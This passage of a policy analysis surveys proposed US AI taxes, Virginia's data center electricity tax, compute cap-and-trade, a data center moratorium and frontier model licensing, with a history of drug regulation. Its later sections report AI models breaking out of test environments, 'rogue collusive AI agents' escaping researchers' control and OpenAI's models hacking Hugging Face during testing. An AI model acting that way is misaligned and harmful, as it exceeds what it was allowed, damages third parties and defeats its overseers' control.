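| **Rep. Greg Casar** (Democrat) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Introduced in August |
| **Sen. Ron Wyden** (Democrat) | A low single-digit percentage of data center operators' receipts, plus an end to some tax breaks | Draft text released in October |
| **Sen. Mark Warner** (Democrat) | Slower tax deductions for AI data centers | Introduced in July |
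| **Rep. Andrea Salinas** (Democrat) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of data center electricity | Introduced in August |
| **Sen. Elizabeth Warren** (Democrat) | A tax based partly on data centers' energy use | Outlined in May, few details |
| **Sen. Bernie Sanders** (independent) | Half the shares of large AI companies | Introduced in June |
| **Dario Amodei** (Anthropic) | 3% of revenue from the use of models | A suggestion, no bill |

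Casar's formula uses two measures to stop companies from gaming one of them, as he explained in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, a company would owe 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its revenue, whichever is greater. A company that sells its tokens at normal prices would owe the 3 percent on revenue. The token measure applies when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for instance because the company gives many away. A company that processed $10 billion worth of tokens and earned $5 billion from them would owe $200 million instead of $150 million.

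Both tax rates in Casar's bill would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent, and the money would pay for public jobs in fields such as construction and child care. An ordinary recession would also raise the tax, even if AI had eliminated no jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) lists two large public-sector unions among the bill's supporters. States, cities, nonprofits and unions could receive grants, which would give these organized groups a reason to defend the tax.

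Wyden would tax whoever operates a data center and sells its services. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would also tax companies like Google, which mostly use their data centers themselves and so have no sales to tax. The government would add a normal profit to the center's costs and tax the company as if its receipts were at least that total. If costs were $800 million and the normal profit were 25 percent of costs, a 3 percent tax would come to $30 million. Most operators would get a reduction for equipment they installed before 2024. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) pairs the tax with a bill to expand unemployment insurance and support workers displaced by AI.

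Wyden's tax applies to sales, regardless of profit. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson warn in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that a 4 percent tax on sales could take 40 percent of the profit of a company that keeps 10 cents of each dollar of sales, and 200 percent if the company keeps 2 cents.

Warner's bill mostly changes when companies pay tax. A company that buys $100 million of servers can now deduct the full cost from its taxable profit at once, which saves it $21 million in tax. Unless the data center met a high environmental standard, the bill would make the company spread the deduction over several years, so it would save the same amount, but later. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, starting with $6.9 billion in 2027. By 2034 it would be reducing tax revenue, because companies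 would be claiming the delayed deductions.

Sanders's bill is the most drastic. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to a public fund, cutting an investor's 10 percent stake to 5 percent. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts and defines AI broadly enough to include chips and data centers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* notes that the bill would reach Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, and that the new shares would dilute the holdings of ordinary people's pension funds. The public fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year but could not sell shares, and Axios found no explanation of where the cash would come from.

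Some AI executives have been receptive to these ideas. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a 3 percent levy a "reasonable solution to the problem" of unemployment caused by AI, though it was against his economic interest. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. Neither company answered when asked whether it supported the actual proposals. These statements, like BP's support for a carbon tax, will mean more if the companies spend money to get a bill passed.

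### Virginia's tax on data center electricity

Virginia has more data centers than any other state and exempts their equipment from sales tax. The exemption cost the state nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. In 2026 the state Senate refused to pass a budget that kept the exemption, while the House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to honor it until its scheduled end in 2035. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* reports a concern that ending it early would damage Virginia's reputation for stable treatment of investors. The dispute was among Democrats, who controlled both chambers and the governor's office.

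The Senate next proposed a fee on data centers' diesel generators, which would have raised $1.2 billion in its second year. With a government shutdown approaching on June 30, the two sides agreed to keep the exemption and charge data centers 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The legislature passed the budget on June 22, and Spanberger signed it on the last day. Virginia's charge, like New York's congestion toll, passed because the government needed money, but Virginia's legislators also had a deadline.

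Electric utilities add the tax to data center operators' monthly bills, and operators also owe it on power they generate themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* describes an exemption for facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year.

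The tax is too low to change much else. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the price of one advanced AI chip at $30,000. If the chip and its cooling draw a kilowatt around the clock, the tax comes to $96 a year, about 0.3 percent of the chip's price. Bornstein and Bedi also cite a proposal to reduce data centers' electricity use with a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly five times Virginia's rate.

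A cap weakens the incentive further. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* explains that the state will keep at most $600 million a year and return any excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach the cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. If data centers used twice that much, refunds would halve the effective rate, and the industry as a whole would pay nothing extra for the growth. The tax therefore resembles a negotiated payment more than a price on electricity. The industry also still gets more than twice as much from the sales tax exemption as it pays in this tax.

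Most of the revenue supports the general budget. According to Fairfax Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*, some goes to places with many data centers, such as Loudoun County. The revenue also helps lower health insurance rates for about 200,000 people. Because of this, Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that Virginia could gain a financial interest in building more data centers. The cap limits that risk because the state gains no more from this tax once collections reach $600 million, but the tax still gives Virginia a reason to keep the data centers it has.

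Virginia's tax will expire on July 1, 2028, unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters will have to win the next vote. Washington's carbon price survived partly because its opponents had to win a vote to end it. Supporters in Virginia can argue that letting the tax expire would leave a $600 million budget gap and make some people's insurance cost more. But the tax has to bring in the revenue first, and *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) reports that in October it was still coming in slowly.

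### Which harms the taxes address

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, criticize lawmakers for arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it should accomplish. The most common aim is to address job loss. Casar, Wyden and Warren would spend the money on workers, and Sanders would distribute wealth to everyone. Salinas's tax would pay for things like public lands, housing and hazardous waste cleanup.

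A small tax on AI could pay for only limited help for displaced workers. If AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year, a 3 percent tax would raise $6 billion. That is enough to give a million displaced workers $6,000 each, but it is only about a tenth of a percent of federal revenue. If AI eliminated many jobs, the rate would have to rise, as Casar's would, or the government would need broader taxes.

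An electricity tax is an indirect way to relieve household power bills, because it helps only if the government spends the money on those bills, and Virginia mostly does not. Utilities build new lines and power plants for data centers, and when the data centers use less power than expected, other customers may have to cover part of the cost. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that charges the companies for this cost directly. Large data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they don't use it. Harder (2026), in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, reports that by October Congress was considering similar ways to make data centers pay more of the grid's costs.

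None of these proposals puts a price on catastrophic risk. Under a 3 percent tax, two developers with $10 billion each in sales would both owe $300 million, even if one took a hundred times the risk of the other. Neither could lower its bill by making its models safer. Sanders's bill comes closest to addressing safety, because the fund would vote its shares and choose directors, who could put public safety ahead of profit. As a part-owner, though, the fund would also have a financial interest in a higher share price.

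Faivre and Cen suggest spending the tax revenue on AI oversight. New York already does this on a small scale by charging large developers to fund its new AI office. A tax like this wouldn't need to track risk, as long as it raised enough to pay for inspectors.

### Passing a tax with 51 votes

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass taxes and spending by simple majority, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Faivre and Cen see this as a significant advantage of taxes over other AI rules. To use reconciliation, both houses first adopt a budget resolution that tells particular committees how much to change revenue or spending. The committees then write the measures, and the Senate may debate the result for no more than 20 hours.

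The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. A senator can object to any provision that does not change revenue or spending, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A 3 percent tax on AI revenue would easily meet this test, while a requirement to test models before release would not. The outcome for a tax with lower rates for safer models is harder to predict, because an opponent could argue that its real purpose was safety. Sanders's rules for company directors would probably draw an objection too.

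Republicans ran into this limit in 2025. Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* reports that a House committee put the moratorium on state AI laws into that year's tax bill. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would affect the budget, but they later voted to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Trump could still veto an AI tax passed through reconciliation, and the Democrats' new majorities will be too small to override him without Republican votes. A tax passed this way is also easy to reverse. In 2022 a Democratic Congress used reconciliation to charge oil and gas companies for excess methane emissions, a policy close to a Pigouvian tax. In 2025 a Republican Congress used the same procedure to postpone the charge until 2034.

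### Moving abroad, and taxing where people use AI

Computing can move more easily than a power plant or a steel mill. Lautz and colleagues warn that the Wyden and Warner plans could drive data centers overseas because neither covers foreign ones. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who gives a similar warning about blocking data centers but thinks companies would build them in America without subsidies. Virginia's rate, at $96 a year for a $30,000 chip, seems too low to make a company leave the country, though it might be enough to decide between two similar states. It also gives companies little reason to use less power. A tax high enough to change how they build AI would also give them more reason to move.

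Irwin and colleagues would avoid this problem by taxing AI where people use it. An American customer would then pay the same tax whether the computer was in Texas or Canada, so moving the computer would not lower the tax. Countries without data centers could also collect revenue. Wyden's staff left foreign data centers for later study but proposed taxing payments to data centers in space.

Taxing use raises the measurement problem again, because only the seller can see how many tokens it processed. Irwin and colleagues propose that the company renting out the computers check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system. A business that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines makes no purchase to tax. Casar's bill would tax such a business if it used the model to cut labor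 costs, but it is hard to prove why a company employs fewer people.

Irwin and colleagues also want to tax only final consumers, as consumption taxes usually do, so businesses would not pay tax on tokens they use to make other products. But this would exempt a company that replaced its accountants with AI, which is the case that worries most supporters of a token tax.

### Innovation and neutrality

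Opponents also argue that a tax would slow a technology whose benefits go mostly to people other than its inventors. AI research creates positive externalities as well as dangers to outsiders, and a tax on all AI discourages both. Irwin and colleagues reply that a token tax harms innovation less than a tax on training compute, because a token tax applies only when someone uses a finished model. It would still do some harm, since developers pay for training with the revenue they expect from use.

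Tax neutrality, the principle that taxes should not favor one choice over another, supports both sides. Lautz and colleagues want data centers taxed under the same rules as any other investment. They argue that existing taxes on profits and capital gains will capture AI's exceptional returns. The Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, makes the same objection in its *Roundtable Weekly*, calling Wyden's changes "discriminatory tax penalties."

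Supporters of AI taxes want the tax system to be neutral between workers and machines. Suppose a company can pay a worker $100,000 or buy an AI service that does the same job for $105,000. The employer's payroll tax raises the cost of the worker to $107,650, so the company buys the AI even though it costs more before tax. A 3 percent token tax would raise the price of the AI to $108,150, and the company would keep the worker. If the AI cost only $20,000, the company would buy it with or without the tax. Neutrality therefore justifies a token tax mainly where workers and machines cost about the same.

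Leddy reports that Patel and Gordon would rather raise taxes on capital generally, because AI's gains are likely to go to investors, who are already taxed more lightly than workers. That would avoid having to define AI, but it would give every business and investor a reason to fight the tax.

### Permits and a moratorium

A cap-and-trade system for computing could charge for risk more directly than these taxes. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes capping the total computing available for the most consequential training runs. Developers would buy and trade permits, and those with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of computing.

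Suppose two developers each want 400 units of computing and a permit costs $1 million. Independent evaluators give the safer developer a multiplier of 0.8 and the other 1.5. The safer developer needs 320 permits and the other needs 600, so the other could save $280 million by matching the safer one's safeguards.

The multiplier would be hard to set, because evaluators would have to express a developer's safety as a single number, and hundreds of millions of dollars would depend on it. Christoph acknowledges that computing is not the same as harm, and that developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold. A government could still start with a rough multiplier and improve it, much as the European Union tightened its carbon market after handing out too many permits. Giving existing developers the first permits for free would win them over, but newcomers would have to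 buy theirs.

Bornstein and Bedi's version of cap-and-trade aims instead to reduce emissions and help small companies compete, by rewarding companies for using less computing to run their models. But more efficient AI is cheaper to use, so people may use more of it. The system also would not make dangerous models more expensive than safe ones.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez instead introduced a bill in March 2026 that would halt construction of new data centers until the country has safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* reports that both sponsors have echoed warnings that AI threatens humanity, and that more than a dozen states have also considered moratoriums.

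A moratorium would limit the strain on local power and land, which a low tax would not. But it would raise no money, and it would give companies a much stronger reason to build abroad. It could also enrich the owners of existing data centers, who could charge more while new competitors were barred, as in Buchanan and Tullock's account of production limits. Developers could still use the computers they already have to train more dangerous models.

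The moratorium's main political advantage is that it would give companies a reason to help pass safeguards, because they could not build until Congress agreed on them. At present, they can keep building for as long as Congress fails to agree.

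## Licensing of frontier AI models

Licensing makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas a developer that faces a tax or a lawsuit can still release a risky model if it is willing to pay. Economists disagree about whether licensing is a good way to control risk, and no American law requires a license for AI. But since June 2026 the White House has in practice decided when some frontier models reach the public, and a Senate bill introduced in December would make approval a legal requirement.

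### What a license would require

A licensing law has to settle several things before the first developer applies:

1. Which models it covers. A limit on training calculations is easy to check but goes out of date. A definition such as "as capable as today's best models" stays current, but developers may not know in advance whether they need a license.
2. What the tests look for, and who runs them. Current proposals concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The testers could be government staff or private firms that the government approves.
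3. Who decides, and by when. The law must also say what happens if the deadline passes without a decision.
4. What follows a refusal. The developer might fix the model and apply again, or appeal to a court.

The effects of a testing law depend partly on what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. CAISI could not block a release under the plan, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI can test six models a year and developers submit twelve. Six models would then reach the public untested. If the law instead made developers wait for an answer, those six would be delayed, perhaps for months, even if all of them were safe.

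Appeals raise a different problem, because few judges can assess a model. *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a discussion of an earlier licensing bill, includes a suggestion that experts should decide on technical grounds and judges should only make sure the process was fair. Courts might also treat a model as a form of speech. An AI licensing office might then have to decide promptly and face quick court review, as the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965.

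### Why economists disagree

Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, which cancels the benefit. A three-month test would cost $1 billion in delay and catch a dangerous model nine times out of ten. Testing would reduce the expected harm to $1 billion and leave society almost $8 billion better off. A developer that could not pay for such a disaster would probably skip the test.

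Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible decision has extra value when better information is coming. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded, so the argument for requiring approval before release is stronger for downloadable models.

The example no longer supports licensing if the chance of a disaster is below about 1 in 900, because the test then costs more than it saves. Nobody can yet estimate the danger of a new model that precisely. Officials may also be too cautious, because they will have to explain themselves to Congress if they approve a dangerous model but will seldom hear complaints from the people a delayed model would have helped.

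Stigler argued that industries use regulation to keep competitors out. Part of his evidence was that state weight limits for trucks tended to be looser where many farmers used trucks and tighter where trucks competed closely with railroads. Licensing could similarly protect a large AI developer, which could afford a long review that would ruin a start-up. The developer would also employ many of the people who know how to test a model, so the licensing office would depend on it for advice and staff.

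Under Shavell's criteria, licensing is easier to justify when developers could not pay for the harm they cause, and harder to justify when officials know less than the applicant. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, so economists who accept his theory can still disagree about whether to require licenses.

### From the 2023 hearings to the White House

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain capability level. An IBM executive at the same hearing opposed a new agency. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that September. It would have required companies to register their most sophisticated models with an independent body, which could audit them. To get a license, a company would have needed programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting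 harmful incidents.

Congress did not pass a licensing law, and some of the support for one disappeared. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous." Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill that autumn. It would have required developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, or face daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill put off a decision on permanent licensing and, according to the text on congress.wiki, asked the department to recommend licensing requirements based on what it learned from the tests.

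Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, which opposes licensing. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The next month Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require companies to prove their models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug."

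### A voluntary review

The order Trump signed in June was much milder than Hassett's description and ruled out a mandatory license. The administration's actions over the following weeks were harsher than the order. Most of the dates below come from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump orders a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models |
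| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removes them from public access |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the framework but does not publish it |
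| December 31 | Deadline from the White House's SI Force for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors |

Formally, developers choose whether to take part. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* explains that participating developers give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. Just Security notes that the president could not have created a mandatory license through this order, because the order cites no law that would allow one.

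Export controls, however, are mandatory. After June 12, every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to hold back its own. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the review licensing in all but name. The threat to Anthropic plausibly explains OpenAI's caution, though OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government or shared its concerns.

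If this is a license, it lacks most of what a licensing law would contain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the June 12 decision apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, not a formal test. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A developer cannot easily appeal a decision based on unpublished rules, and the secrecy makes abuse easier. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries that a president could give one party early access before an election or hold back a competitor of a favored company. The right-leaning James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory "choke point" will become a tool of power for a later administration.

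The review was quick to start because it needed no vote in Congress, and a later president could end it as quickly.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December Congress had three main bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues compare them in Transformer.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Required before release | Not required, but the government can block a dangerous model | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block a release |
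| **Testing** | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Binding safety standards** | Through the conditions for approval | None set by the federal government | Set by the government |
| **Sponsors** | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| **Stage** | Introduced December 3 | Revised from a July bill | Discussion draft |

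Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act is stricter in other ways. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research, so it could ban fully automated research.

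The FRONTIER Act would require less of developers. The July version required a public report on each new frontier model and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's law. That version had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Lori Trahan, has not formally joined the revised bill, though the two are still talking.

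When AI rules take effect may matter as much as what they require. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. Hochul paused New York's toll at a similar point in the election cycle. A new president could weaken the AI rules before anyone had much experience of them. Congress could reduce this risk by starting with tests that CAISI already knows how to run.

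### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Leaders of several AI developers now want the government to be able to stop their companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies. The government could block risky training and releases. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in early December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture."

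The waiting period is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because it would slow the leading developers most. Suppose the leader produces a much stronger model every 180 days and uses each one to build the next. A 75-day wait would stretch each cycle to 255 days, while a competitor catching up with older models might not have to wait at all. Sacks's accusation of capture fits the requirement for resident evaluators better, since that would burden small companies most.

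Sacks can also point to Anthropic's lobbying. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had publicly supported since June. Amodei's November plan goes much further than the draft.

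### How drug licensing began

The United States already licenses medicines, and two disasters helped create that system. The food and drug law of 1906 banned false labels and contaminated products, but companies could still sell new drugs without showing that they were safe. In 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Congress for a stronger law. The bill stalled for five years. Medicine makers fought it, and many newspapers that depended on their advertising gave it little support.

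In autumn 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of an antibacterial drug, dissolved in a sweet-tasting poison related to antifreeze. The company had not tested its toxicity. The drug killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and one mother wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about watching her young daughter die. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir," which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object.

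An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that system to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad, off the American market. From 1960 she repeatedly told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill, mainly because of high prices. A committee had just weakened the bill when The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress unanimously passed a stronger version that October. The FDA now had to approve each drug before sale, and companies had to prove that it worked.

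The second disaster, thalidomide, did not closely match the law it led to. The drug was unsafe, and existing rules had mostly kept it off the US market. The law's requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's bill, though his main proposals, on prices, did not survive. The scandal made Congress act, but what it enacted came largely from the bill already before it.

Drug approval has lasted, though economists still argue about how much harm it does. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that consumers had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962. A later comparison found that drug research had become less productive in both Britain and the United States, but more so in the United States, so regulation probably caused part of the decline. Approval may have kept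 its support because patients see the drugs they take but not the ones that never reached them.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 worked the same way

The AI incidents of 2026 put licensing on the agenda much as the poisonings did, but they have not yet produced a law. In July members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In September *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) pointed to researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents." That month *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe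 models. When Rep. Sara Jacobs's office published the SAFE AI Act's outline, she complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies.

It is too early to say the comparison fails, because Congress took about eight months to act after the 1937 poisonings and fewer than five have passed since the Hugging Face hack became public. But there are reasons to expect the hack to have a weaker effect. The poisonings hurt children, while the hack hurt a company and gave the public no victims to picture. President Trump also dismisses the danger of an AI takeover, whereas President Kennedy backed a stronger drug law in 1962.

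The remedy also fits the AI incidents less well. A simple toxicity test would have stopped Massengill's product. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so a license that applied only at release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act's checks before internal use fit better, although a court might have to decide whether a company's own safety test counts as use.

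The drug cases also make disasters seem more likely to change the law than they are, because people remember the disasters that did. The cap on oil companies' damages, for example, stayed in place after Deepwater Horizon. The White House's action in June is further evidence that a disaster is not strictly necessary for government to act. Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do was enough to start a government review within two months, although Congress did not pass a law.

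### Private overseers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the testers instead of the models. The Commerce Department would decide which private firms were qualified, and each of the largest developers would have to use one. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the firm, called an independent verification organization, would judge whether the developer's safety plan was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would check whether the developer followed the plan. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark proposed a version of licensing testers in 2019.

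That division addresses a weakness in California's law, under which a developer can comply by following a poor plan. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares the verifiers to crash testers. Under the Obernolte-Trahan bill it describes, CAISI would define acceptable risk, and the verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If they found a product too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

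Supporters expect private verifiers to adapt faster than a federal agency and to pay enough to attract experts. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), from the sponsors of an earlier draft, calls such firms "inherently more agile than a federal regulator." Several verifiers would also be harder for one president to control than a single licensing office.

An evaluator may want to please the company that pays it. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But an evaluator that reports a serious problem could still lose future work, because the developer could hire someone else the next year.

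A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays auditors, and whether anyone checks their work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that had to hire private pollution auditors. Under this system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

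AI tests would be harder to recheck than smoke measurements because a model's danger is harder to measure, but assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund would be no harder. The July version of the FRONTIER Act took a weaker precaution. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, it required the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors had remained independent.

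Like holders of carbon permits, private verifiers would have a reason to oppose repeal, but they might also lobby for tests that no longer improved safety. The SI Force's deadline could start a private verification industry before Congress votes on any of the bills.
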